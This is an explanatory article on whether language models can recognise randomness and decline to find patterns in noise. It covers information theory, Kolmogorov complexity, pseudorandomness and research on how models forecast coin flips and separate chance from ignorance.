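# Can language models recognise randomness and decline to explain noise?

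## What it means for data to have no pattern left to find

Some data contain nothing to learn beyond the probabilities that produced them. Examples include the flips of a fair coin and the results of a trial of a drug that does nothing. A good analyst states the probabilities and stops. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a good deal of data analysis. Some answer questions about numbers that a user pastes into the prompt, while others act as data-analysis agents that write and run code on a dataset and report a conclusion. Whether these systems can tell when to stop depends first on what it means for data to have no pattern left to find.

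Suppose someone flips a fair coin ten times, gets TTTHHHTHHH (T for tails, H for heads) and asks a stranger to explain the result. The stranger could point out that the flips mostly come in threes and that heads lead by six to four. Both remarks are true, but neither helps predict the eleventh flip, which will land heads with probability one half. This sequence is also just as likely as a messier-looking one, since a fair coin gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences the same chance. The right explanation is "a fair coin did this", though the stranger may well feel that it explains nothing.

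### What a bad prediction costs

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers first train a base model on next-token prediction alone, then turn it into an assistant by post-training, which uses examples, human preferences and graded tasks.

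Temperature is a setting that controls how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, it uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower settings favour the likelier tokens, and higher settings make the probabilities more even. If a model gives heads 60% and tails 40%, it will write "heads" 60% of the time at temperature 1, about 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, and every time at temperature 0.

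Language models are trained to reduce log loss. If a model gave probability q to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is log₂(1/q) bits, which is 0 bits if the model was certain, 1 bit if q was one half, and 3.3 bits if q was one in ten. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that a standard coding method can turn any predictor into a file compressor, and that the length of the compressed file is almost exactly the predictor's total log loss. Finding a pattern in data is therefore equivalent to predicting the data better and to storing it in fewer bits.

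How low can the loss go? Suppose a source produces each outcome x with probability p(x) and a model gives it probability q(x). Then, on average,

expected log loss = entropy of the source + divergence of the model from the source

or, in symbols, Σ p(x) log₂ 1/q(x) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)/q(x).

A model's expected log loss is the entropy of the source plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source and the model. The entropy depends only on the source, so no model can reduce it. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the source's. A forecaster therefore minimises its expected log loss by reporting the probabilities it believes, which makes log loss a proper scoring rule.

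A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A model that gives heads a 90% probability has a loss of 0.15 bits when the coin lands heads and 3.32 bits when it lands tails, which averages to 1.74. The extra 0.74 bits come from predicting a pattern that is not there. The table also shows the loss for each predicted probability on the stranger's ten flips.

| Model's probability of heads | Bits per flip on the ten flips already seen | Expected bits per flip on new flips |
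|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 90% | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| 99% | 2.67 | 3.33 |

The model in the 60% row matches the observed share of heads, so it predicts the old flips better than the true probability does but the new flips worse. It has learned noise, the part of the data that carries no information about new data. A model that memorised the whole sequence would have zero loss on the old flips and, if it assigned its predictions 100% probability, unlimited loss on new ones.

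One remedy is the minimum description length principle, which scores a theory by the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to encode the data with its help. Over ten flips, the 60% theory saves about 0.3 bits in encoding the data, but stating a bias to the nearest ten percent takes about 3. The theory would start to shorten the total description only after a hundred flips or so at the same rate.

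Ordinary text also has a floor below which a model's loss cannot fall, but nobody knows exactly where it is. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted curves of loss against computing power in several domains. It took the level at which each curve flattens as an estimate of the data's entropy, and the remaining loss as the divergence between the data's true distribution and the model's. The floor also depends on how much context the model can see. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) found that uncertainty about the next token falls roughly as a power law as the preceding context grows, in both simple stories and Wikipedia articles. For a fair coin, the floor stays at 1 bit per flip however many earlier flips the model has seen.

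Real patterns also have to stand out from accidental ones. Cagnetta and colleagues note that a sample of P tokens produces spurious correlations of around 1/√P, so a model can use a true correlation only once it exceeds that size. For ten coin flips the figure is about 0.3, which is large enough that someone could mistake an accidental correlation for a real pattern.

### Strings that no rule can shorten

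Entropy describes a source, so it can't be used to tell whether one particular string of flips is random. A fair coin gives HHHHHHHHHH the same probability as any other sequence of ten. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed a definition for single strings in the 1960s. The complexity of a string, now usually called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it and halts. A million heads in a row have a very short program, which needs little more than a loop and the number one million. Any string of n bits has a program of about n bits, which simply contains the string and an instruction to print it. A string is random when no much shorter program prints it. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by up to a fixed number of bits, which is too small to matter much for ten thousand flips but large enough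 to make the definition nearly meaningless for ten.

Almost all strings are random in this sense, as a counting argument shows. A program is itself a string of bits. There is one string of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on, so there are 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 programs of length n − 10 or less. Each prints at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so the share that a program can shorten by 10 bits or more is below 2⁻⁹, or 1 in 512. This bound also gives a test for pattern. If an analyst fixes the programming language in advance and then finds a complete description at least 10 bits shorter than the string, fair coin flips would produce a string that compressible less than once in 500 tries.

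Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, describes a scientific theory as a program that reproduces the observations. A theory is useful only if it is shorter than the observations, so random observations have no useful theory.

A string can be random without anyone being able to prove it. Chaitin recalls a programming course at Columbia University where students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. Even when they failed to beat the best entry, they could never prove that nobody would. He later showed why. If some procedure could certify, without error, that particular strings have complexity above a billion bits, a program could run it through all possible proofs in order and print the first string that passes. That program needs only the fixed search routine and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write down. It would therefore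 be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that supposedly has no program shorter than a billion bits. Because of this contradiction, the procedure can never certify such a string. Every sound system of proof has a limit, set by its own size, above which it cannot certify any string as random.

Anyone can prove that a string has a pattern by producing it, but nobody can prove that a long string has none. The theorem still allows strong evidence that a pattern is absent. If the analyst knows that a coin produced the string, the counting argument makes it more than 99.8% likely that no rule saves 10 bits. Statistical tests can also rule out particular patterns, such as a biased coin or a tendency to alternate. A careful verdict on a series is therefore "no rule found among those tried", perhaps with "and the source gives no reason to expect one".

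### Noise for one observer and not for another

Computers mostly do without coins. They use pseudorandom generators, which are fixed rules that stretch a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. One of the simplest, which *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) examines, multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c and keeps the remainder after division by m:

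next = (a × last + c) mod m

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 7, the rule gives 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. Write T for anything below 8 and H for the rest, and out comes TTTHHHTHHH, the stranger's ten flips. For someone who knows the constants and the seed, the eleventh is no gamble at all: the next number is 9, so heads. (The match is poor evidence that a generator was really at work. At this modulus the rule has 3,840 possible settings, and there are only 1,024 sequences of ten flips to hit.)

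So the same ten letters can hold 10 bits of irreducible randomness for one observer and none for another. Irreducible randomness must be defined relative to an observer, as variation that the observer cannot predict better than by stating the right probabilities, however much it studies the data.

Studying the data can sometimes recover the rule that generated it. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained small transformers, the neural networks behind language models, on the output of a harder-to-predict family of generators. With a 16-bit hidden state, a model trained on a single type of generator predicted new sequences almost perfectly after seeing 128 numbers, even when the generator used constants absent from the training data. When a simpler generator revealed only the top bit of each number, the model still reached 95% accuracy by the 256th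 number. But the context required grew as about ½√m, where m is the generator's modulus. NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, uses a generator from the same family with a 128-bit state. If the trend held that far, a model would need some nine billion billion numbers before it could predict the next, so the output would be noise for practical purposes.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a theory of what an observer with limited computing time can learn. Among the models that run within the time limit, it takes the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected log loss. The program length is the amount of structure the observer can extract, called epiplexity. The expected log loss is the amount of information that looks random to that observer, called time-bounded entropy. Fair coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost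 no epiplexity. It also proves that the output of a cryptographically secure generator has almost the same profile for any observer restricted to polynomial time (the usual theoretical stand-in for "feasible"). If a secure generator stretches 100 random bits into a million, the output contains only 100 bits of randomness for an observer with unlimited computing time, but close to a million for a feasible one. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which is unproven, but modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

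Experiments by Finzi and colleagues with cellular automata show the split in trained models. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. All three tasks are deterministic, and the programs that generate them are nearly identical.

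- Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result and had little to learn.
- Under rule 30, the loss did not improve. The models faced a deterministic process and could do no better than with coin flips.
- Under rule 54, the loss kept falling as computing power grew, because the output mixes randomness with structure that a model can pick up bit by bit.

In a separate test with only 8 steps of rule 30, a model did learn to predict the result from the starting row, and its error fell to the theoretical minimum. When it had to predict the starting row from the result, its error stayed above the minimum. Whether the same rule's output counted as noise therefore depended on the number of steps and the direction of prediction.

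A flat loss curve therefore shows at most that a particular observer, with a given amount of computation, has found no pattern it can use. The process may still follow a rule, but this evidence is usually enough to decide whether to report a pattern.

### Chance, ignorance and false findings

Philosophers also disagree about what "random" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* argues that chance belongs to the process and not to its outcome. A coin placed heads up and a coin that lands heads after a toss show the same face, but only the toss involved chance. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, treats randomness as a matter of what an observer can predict, which is close to the usage here. The encyclopedia adds that, on the conventional view, classical physics contains no basic chances, and the best candidates for those come from quantum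 mechanics. A coin toss may therefore resemble a pseudorandom generator, with the flick of the thumb determining the result as a seed determines the generator's output.

In data analysis, it is useful to distinguish uncertainty that more knowledge would remove from uncertainty that it would not. The first kind, called epistemic, comes from the forecaster's ignorance, and the second, called aleatoric, comes from chance in the process itself. The right forecast for a coin known to be fair is 50% heads, and it is still 50% after a thousand flips. The right forecast for a bent coin whose bias is unknown may also be 50%, but twenty flips could change it a good deal. The 50% forecast alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present, but a formula can separate them if the forecaster can say how its forecast would change with more information.

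Data can also look random because information is missing. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves that no model, whatever its size, can recover more about the right answer than its input contains. He divides the remaining uncertainty into a part that more context would remove, as when a doctor orders another test, and a part that no context would remove. His examples of the second part are matters of taste, such as creative writing, but a fair coin also belongs there, because past flips contain no information about the next one and thinking harder about them cannot help. A dataset that lacks the column that determines the outcome looks just as noisy, but in that case the right response is to ask for the column.

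Apophenia is seeing a meaningful pattern in random material. The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word in 1958 for an early stage of schizophrenia, but it now also covers ordinary cases, such as a gambler who is sure that tails is due. Researchers measure it in people and machines with null data, which they build so that the effect or predictor in question does not exist. The false-positive rate is how often the subject reports a finding anyway.

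A subject can achieve a low false-positive rate by never reporting anything, so we also need to measure the detection rate, or power, which is how often the subject reports a finding when there is a real effect. Suppose the stranger calls a coin biased whenever at least eight of ten flips land the same way. This rule gives a false positive for 11% of fair coins. It detects 93% of coins that land heads 90% of the time, but only 18% of coins that land heads 60% of the time. Requiring at least nine matching flips cuts false positives to 2%, but also cuts detection of the 90% coins to 74%. No rule for ten flips gives both a low false-positive rate and a high detection rate, and trying many rules on the same flips produces false positives more often than using any one of them alone.

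### Several abilities under one name

"Recognising randomness" covers at least five abilities, and a language model may have some without the others.

The most basic form of recognising randomness is knowing the probabilities, which for a fair coin means giving heads a 50% chance after TTTHHHTHHH or any other run. Log loss rewards this directly. The usual measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that also knows why it is uncertain will treat a fair coin differently from a bent coin of unknown bias, even though it forecasts 50% for both. For instance, it might ask for more flips of the bent coin.

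Drawing at random concerns what a model outputs. A user who asks for a hundred coin flips wants about fifty heads in no particular order. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities will fail at this if the software runs it at temperature 0, because it will write the same face every time.

Judging a series means deciding whether coin flips that somebody else produced follow a rule. By Chaitin's theorem, the answer "no rule" can never be proved, so judging well depends on searching sensibly and knowing how much a pattern must shorten the description of the flips before it counts.

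At the end of an analysis, the model also has to report that it found nothing, either by writing "no effect" or by explicitly declining to offer a pattern, which researchers call abstention. It has to do this even when the user has asked for an explanation and many plausible ones are available. A model could judge every series correctly and still fail here, just as a person who knows a coin is fair might still point to a pattern in the tosses when pressed for one.

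## Inferring a chance process from a sequence in the prompt

When a user pastes coin flips into a prompt, the model's weights stay fixed, so the model can learn about the coin only from the text in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Coin flips are useful for studying it because a short formula gives the right forecast after every flip, and researchers can compare the model's probabilities with those forecasts.

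### The ideal forecast

Suppose a predictor knows that a coin produced the flips but has no idea of its bias, so it treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A coin that lands heads with probability θ would produce a particular sequence with h heads in n flips with probability θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ. The predictor weights each θ by this number and takes the average, which works out as

probability of heads next = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

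This is the share of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the observed flips. Statisticians call the method Beta-Bernoulli updating because a Beta distribution describes the weights and a Bernoulli distribution describes a single flip.

On the stranger's flips, TTTHHHTHHH, the forecast probability of heads starts at 1/2, drops to 1/5 after the first three tails and ends at 7/12, or about 58%. With more flips, it settles near the coin's true probability. For a fair coin, the forecast is typically off by about 13 percentage points after ten flips, 5 after a hundred and 1.6 after a thousand.

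The formula ignores the order of the flips, so it would still give 50% after a thousand flips that alternated perfectly. An ideal predictor therefore also keeps some belief in rival hypotheses, such as "the first three flips repeat forever". Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 100 on this rival against a fair coin. The first three flips change nothing, because any block is as likely as any other under both hypotheses. After that, the coin gives each flip a probability of one half and the rival gives it 1 or 0. Each match doubles the odds on the rival, and a single mismatch eliminates it. Here is what happens if the flips go on repeating HTT:

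| Flips read | Odds, repeat to coin | Probability that the next flip continues the block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 100 | 50% |
| 6 | 8 to 100 | 54% |
| 9 | 64 to 100 | 70% |
| 12 | 512 to 100 | 92% |
| 15 | 4,096 to 100 | 99% |

After nine flips, HTTHTTHTT looks like a pattern to most people, but this predictor still assigns a higher probability to a fair coin than to a repeating HTT sequence. A tail on the tenth flip would rule out the repeating sequence.

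Another possible hypothesis, less strict than exact repetition, is that the block repeats with a 10% chance of error at each flip. Each match then multiplies the odds of this hypothesis against fair flips by 1.8, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.2. If the flips are fair, matches and mismatches are equally likely, so the hypothesis loses an average of 0.74 bits per flip, the same as a constant 90% forecast of heads.

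### A sharp switch to repetition

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, looked for this switch in real language models. They worked mostly with text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. They also tested two versions of ChatGPT, two of GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, three earlier OpenAI models, and some open models (Llama 2, Mixtral and Tulu 2), but they did not test every model on every task.

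In the prediction task, the prompt contained a repeating block such as HTT, and the researchers added up the probability that the model gave to continuations that kept the cycle going. Only 3 of the 64 possible six-flip continuations do, so the chance level is about 5%. With a short context, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct treated the flips as roughly random. With more repetitions, its probability for the cycle climbed steeply to almost 100%, even when the prompt described the source as a weighted coin. On longer blocks, text-davinci-003 changed more smoothly and did not become certain.

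The judgement task was to say whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced the flips. Across nine repeating patterns, GPT-3.5 confidently classified short sequences as random and, above a threshold length that differed by pattern, classified longer ones as non-random with equal confidence.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret the sharp change as a sign that the model selects one hypothesis at a time instead of averaging over several. The sharpness alone is weak evidence for this, because exact averaging in the worked example also takes the belief in a repeat from 10% to 90% within about six matching flips. More importantly for noise, the contexts that triggered the switch really did repeat, so a good predictor should switch there too. The results are therefore evidence that the model can detect real repeats, but they don't measure how often it wrongly detects one in a random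 sequence.

The generation task asked the model for flips from a coin with a stated chance of tails. The researchers gave the model one head to start and collected 200 sequences of 50 flips at each of 13 settings. The share of tails in text-davinci-003's output followed the stated chance, but it varied less from sequence to sequence than it would with real flips, and long runs were too rare. People make the same mistake, called the gambler's fallacy, when they think tails is due after several heads.

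To compare the model with people, Bigelow and colleagues used a simple account of human randomness in which a person remembers only the last few flips and tries to balance them:

probability of tails next = 2 × (stated chance of tails) − (share of tails in the last five flips)

with the result held between 0 and 1. The last five of the stranger's flips, HTHHH, contain one tail, so for a fair coin the rule gives tails 80%. This Window Average model matched GPT-3.5's output better than independent flips did. It did not explain everything, since GPT-3.5 also reused some stretches of 20 flips more often than the rule predicts. And when the stated chance was exactly 50%, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models mostly wrote heads and tails in strict alternation, so the main comparison used 51%.

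The two GPT-4 versions stayed even closer to the stated average than text-davinci-003. Both ChatGPT versions often kept repeating tails when the stated chance of tails was above one half. The open models with more than 50 billion parameters gave results similar to GPT-3.5's.

### Learning a coin's bias

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and the Pythia family. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated. Models tuned to follow instructions matched the stated bias somewhat better, mainly for coins that always landed the same way.

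Examples worked better than descriptions. Three flips in the prompt noticeably improved the forecasts, but even with a hundred, the forecasts did not fully match the coin's probabilities. Larger Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters, were no better at this and often slightly worse.

Gupta and colleagues tested how models update by showing them 50 flips from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, then 50 from one that landed heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Beta-Bernoulli updating did not fit the models' forecasts, but a discounted version fitted much better. The discounted version multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new flip. All flips count equally if γ = 1, and each flip counts half as much as the next if γ = 0.5.

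The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. The total count under this rule levels off at 1/(1 − γ), so the base model effectively uses about eight flips of evidence and the tuned model about two. γ was also lower after tuning in Gemma 2, but in Mistral 7B it rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

Some forgetting makes sense when a coin might change, as this one did. On a fair coin, however, forgetting keeps the forecast from settling at 50%. The forecast would typically stay about 13 points away with γ = 0.88 and about 30 points away with γ = 0.47, however many flips the model read. The abstract's conclusion that models update "in a Bayesian manner" therefore holds much better for the direction of the updates than for their size.

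Later experiments also found that models' forecasts were too extreme or not extreme enough. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a hundred flips, one per turn of a conversation, and compared each forecast with (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in the n flips so far. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished the coins more clearly, but their forecasts were often near 0 or 1 when the formula gave a much less extreme value.

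Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much evidence supports a model's forecast, which the forecast alone does not show. They showed nine open models a record of coin flips, added sixteen more flips, and used the change in forecast to calculate how many new flips the original record was equivalent to. For an ideal predictor, a record of 64 flips is equivalent to 64 new ones. When the models stated an estimate, the record was equivalent to only 20 to 53, and models with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

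The answer also depended on how the researchers asked. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities for the next flip followed the recorded flips fairly well, but its stated estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses barely changed. Gemma 3 12B's next-flip probabilities shifted away from the side the new flips favoured, much as in the gambler's fallacy.

Counting the flips largely fixed the problem. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the totals and then gave 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67. Li and colleagues also found values near 64 for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary of the counts only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the flips written out, though an ideal predictor would weight them equally.

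### Hidden structure and pure noise

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on chance processes more complex than a coin. It used hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a letter at each step. The language models read sequences of 20,000 letters, and their predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters before levelling off. The researchers could also decode from the models' internal activations how likely each hidden state was, given the letters so far. Qwen3.5-9B ended up about as accurate as a predictor that knew the process but used only the last three to five letters. The researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, so this is a favourable case.

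In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) compared models with a harder standard, the exact Bayesian forecast for bit strings printed by short programs on a tiny computer. They calculated it by enumerating 86 million such programs and giving shorter ones more weight. Models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But of the 46 model set-ups that exposed their probabilities, 45 gave forecasts that were further from the Bayesian one than a uniform guess among 0, 1 and "end". Larger models answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities were no closer to the Bayesian forecast. The models weren't told about the tiny computer, so part of the gap may come from different but reasonable starting assumptions.

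Large base models do fairly well on pure noise. *Language Modeling Is Compression* includes a test on random data, which no method can shorten on average. Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, made the file 0.8% larger, compared with 3.2% for Llama 2 7B and 8.8% for Chinchilla 1B. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled its size because they kept predicting Wikipedia-like text. The increase reflects the total length added by false predictions, so the larger models mostly avoided making confident ones.

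In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, a model built for numerical series, on random walks. These series move by a random step each time, so the last value is the best forecast. The model's error was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value, so any false trends it projected did little harm. But when the researchers supplied a second series that revealed the future exactly, the error fell only to 0.98 times that baseline. The model's low error on random walks is less impressive given that it barely improved with this information.

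### When copying goes wrong

Once a text has mentioned Granny Susie, the next "Granny" will probably be followed by "Susie". *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) uses this example to explain a circuit that transformers of many sizes develop. Two attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, together find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Researchers call the head that does the copying an induction head.

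Models rely heavily on these heads to learn from a prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching them off reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

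Copying works on text because a matching word is strong evidence that an earlier passage is repeating. If a word had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing anyway, seeing it where a repeat would put it can raise the odds of a repeat a thousandfold. A matching coin flip can only double them, so it takes about ten matching flips to provide as much evidence as that one word. If a model gives matching flips the weight it learned to give matching words, it will start copying far too soon.

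*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measures how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as last time. In a sequence of fair coin flips this happens half the time, so predicting the next flip by copying what followed last time is no better than guessing.

Long random sequences also contain many repeated patterns. After a thousand fair flips, the last eight have almost always occurred earlier in the same order, but what followed them does not help predict the next flip. An ideal predictor accounts for this by dividing the small prior probability it assigns to repetition among all the places a repeat could start. With a thousand places, it needs about ten more matching flips to offset this division.

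The stranger's flips contain such a match, since they end in HHH and the earlier HHH was followed by a tail. The table compares several rules for predicting the eleventh flip, and its last column gives the expected loss if the coin is fair. The discounted rows use Gupta and colleagues' fitted values with an even starting belief, so they show what the fitted rules predict, not the models' measured output. The 90% confidence in the copying row is only an illustration.

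| Rule | Probability of heads | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 1.00 |
| (h + 1)/(n + 2) | 58% | 1.02 |
| Discounted counts, Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 1.11 |
| Window Average | 20% | 1.32 |
| Copy what followed HHH, with 90% confidence | 10% | 1.74 |
| Discounted counts, Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 94% | 2.09 |

None of these coin-flip studies directly tests whether current models copy accidental repeats. A direct test would take many random sequences whose last eight flips also appear earlier in the sequence, and check whether the model favours the flip that followed them the first time. The compression result is reassuring but limited, because long accidental matches are much rarer in random bytes than in coin flips.

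Two papers give some reason to suspect copying. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, found that models resort to repeating themselves as their uncertainty grows, though more capable models tend to invent facts instead. *Context parroting* (2025) describes how Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2, often forecasts chaotic systems by finding a similar stretch of the past and copying what came next. This is sensible for a chaotic system, which follows a rule and returns close to earlier states, but with noise it would produce a detailed false forecast.

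Some neurons also counteract overconfident copying. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each repeated once. The model became much more confident during the repeat, while certain neurons pushed its probabilities back towards an even spread.

Experiments with labelled examples come closest to testing whether models copy from noise. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, showed base models of up to 8 billion parameters eight descriptions of animals, each labelled with one of five nonsense words ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"). Given a new description of a dog, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian reader would have ignored such varied nonsense. That seems too strong, because a sensible reader might also infer that the answers are supposed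 to be nonsense words. But the result shows that meaningless labels can determine the form of the answer.

A model can also reproduce noise without losing accuracy on new cases. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), transformers trained on a simple two-way classification task read examples in which 20% of the labels were wrong. They reproduced the wrong labels for those examples but still classified every new case correctly. When the labels of the new cases were also noisy, accuracy could fall to chance on high-dimensional inputs.

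## Telling chance from ignorance

A language model might give a 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads and a 50% chance that some village it has never read about has a railway station. Both forecasts may be the best it can make. But someone could settle the question about the village by checking a map, while further study would not improve the forecast for the coin. Log loss does not measure whether the model can tell these cases apart, because a 50% forecast gives a loss of exactly 1 bit in both.

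Nobody can tell from a forecast alone whether its uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove that any set of probabilities could be exactly right or badly wrong, depending on the true distribution of answers. A 50% forecast diverges from the true distribution by 0 bits if a fair coin decides the answer and by 1 bit if the answer is definitely yes. Any score computed only from the forecast is the same in both cases.

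### Splitting the entropy

To express ignorance, a forecaster needs more than one hypothesis. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains that a predictor committed to a single hypothesis can express only chance, because that hypothesis already fixes the probabilities. A Bayesian forecaster instead spreads its belief over several hypotheses, such as the possible biases of a bent coin. Its uncertainty then splits into two parts:

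total entropy = expected entropy under each hypothesis + mutual information

or, in symbols, H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ), where Y is the answer and θ is the hypothesis.

The total is the entropy of the forecaster's overall forecast, which is the average of the forecasts under each hypothesis. The expected entropy is the average of the entropies under each hypothesis, weighted by how likely the forecaster considers each hypothesis. This is the uncertainty that would remain on average if the forecaster learned the true hypothesis, so it measures chance. The mutual information is how much learning the true hypothesis would reduce the entropy on average, so it measures ignorance.

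For the village there are two hypotheses, station and no station, and each one makes the answer certain. The expected entropy is therefore 0 and all the uncertainty is ignorance. For a coin known to be fair there is only one hypothesis, so all the uncertainty is chance. A bent coin has some of each:

| Question | Forecast of heads or yes | Total (bits) | Chance (bits) | Ignorance (bits) | Probability that two answers match |
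|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |
| Bent coin, every bias equally likely | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 67% |
| The same bent coin after TTTHHHTHHH | 58% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 55% |
| Station in an unknown village | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |

The ten flips barely change the total for the bent coin, but they remove about four fifths of the ignorance.

The formula is harder to apply to a language model because the hypotheses would be all the settings of the model's weights that fit its training data, and a developer normally has only one. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the two extremes. If every member spreads its probability evenly over the answers, the uncertainty comes from chance. It comes from ignorance if each member puts all its probability on one answer but the members disagree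 on which.

Training several large models is expensive, and Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, note that no practical method can estimate the mutual information for a single model of this size. They use variance instead of entropy. If p is the probability of "yes" under a hypothesis, then

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

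At a 50% forecast, the total variance is 0.25. For the fair coin, all of it comes from the average of p(1 − p), which measures chance, and for the village, all of it comes from the variance of p, which measures ignorance. One way to approximate the variance of p from a single model is to calculate how sharply the answer's probability would change if the weights changed slightly.

This estimate of ignorance has done poorly at spotting wrong answers. Researchers usually score such tests by AUROC, the probability that a measure rates a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports an average of 0.52 on trivia questions and 0.55 on questions about common misconceptions. The probability that a model assigned to its own answer being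 true scored 0.69 and 0.55 on the same questions. The paper's explanation for the trivia result is that models can be as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. But most trivia questions have one right answer, so nearly all the uncertainty about them should be ignorance, and a good measure of ignorance should score higher than 0.52.

### Asking for two answers

A simpler test, which needs no list of hypotheses, is to have the forecaster predict whether two independent answers to the same question will match. A forecaster who gives 50% to each answer should expect two flips of a fair coin to match 50% of the time, and two people who correctly look up the village to agree 100% of the time. For the bent coin, the figure is 67%, because one head raises the probability of another to two thirds.

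The pair test measures the same thing as the variance formula. For yes/no answers, the probability that the two answers match exceeds what independent answers would give by twice the variance of p. That excess is 0 for the fair coin, 17 percentage points for the bent coin and 50 for the village.

The test requires the model to forecast both answers together, or to forecast one after being given the other. Sampling the model twice in separate conversations does not work, because at temperature 1 a model that assigns the station a probability of 50% will give different answers half the time, just as it would for the coin.

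Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to do this in *Experts Don't Cheat*. The training data contain two independent answers to each question, and the model can use one when predicting the other. If its probabilities are already right, the extra answer doesn't improve its prediction, so the amount by which its forecast changes shows how much it had left to learn. In a workshop version, Johnson and colleagues report that the method beat other ways of filtering a model's output on a synthetic task about the digits of π. These digits look random but are fixed, so a model that has not learned one should behave as it does with the village.

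The answers in each pair have to be independent. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) considers a developer who has only one answer per question and copies it to make a pair. The copies always match, so the model learns that every pair matches and treats even coin flips as facts it has yet to learn. The paper concludes that training on single answers can reveal only the total uncertainty, unless the developer makes some assumption about how the data arose.

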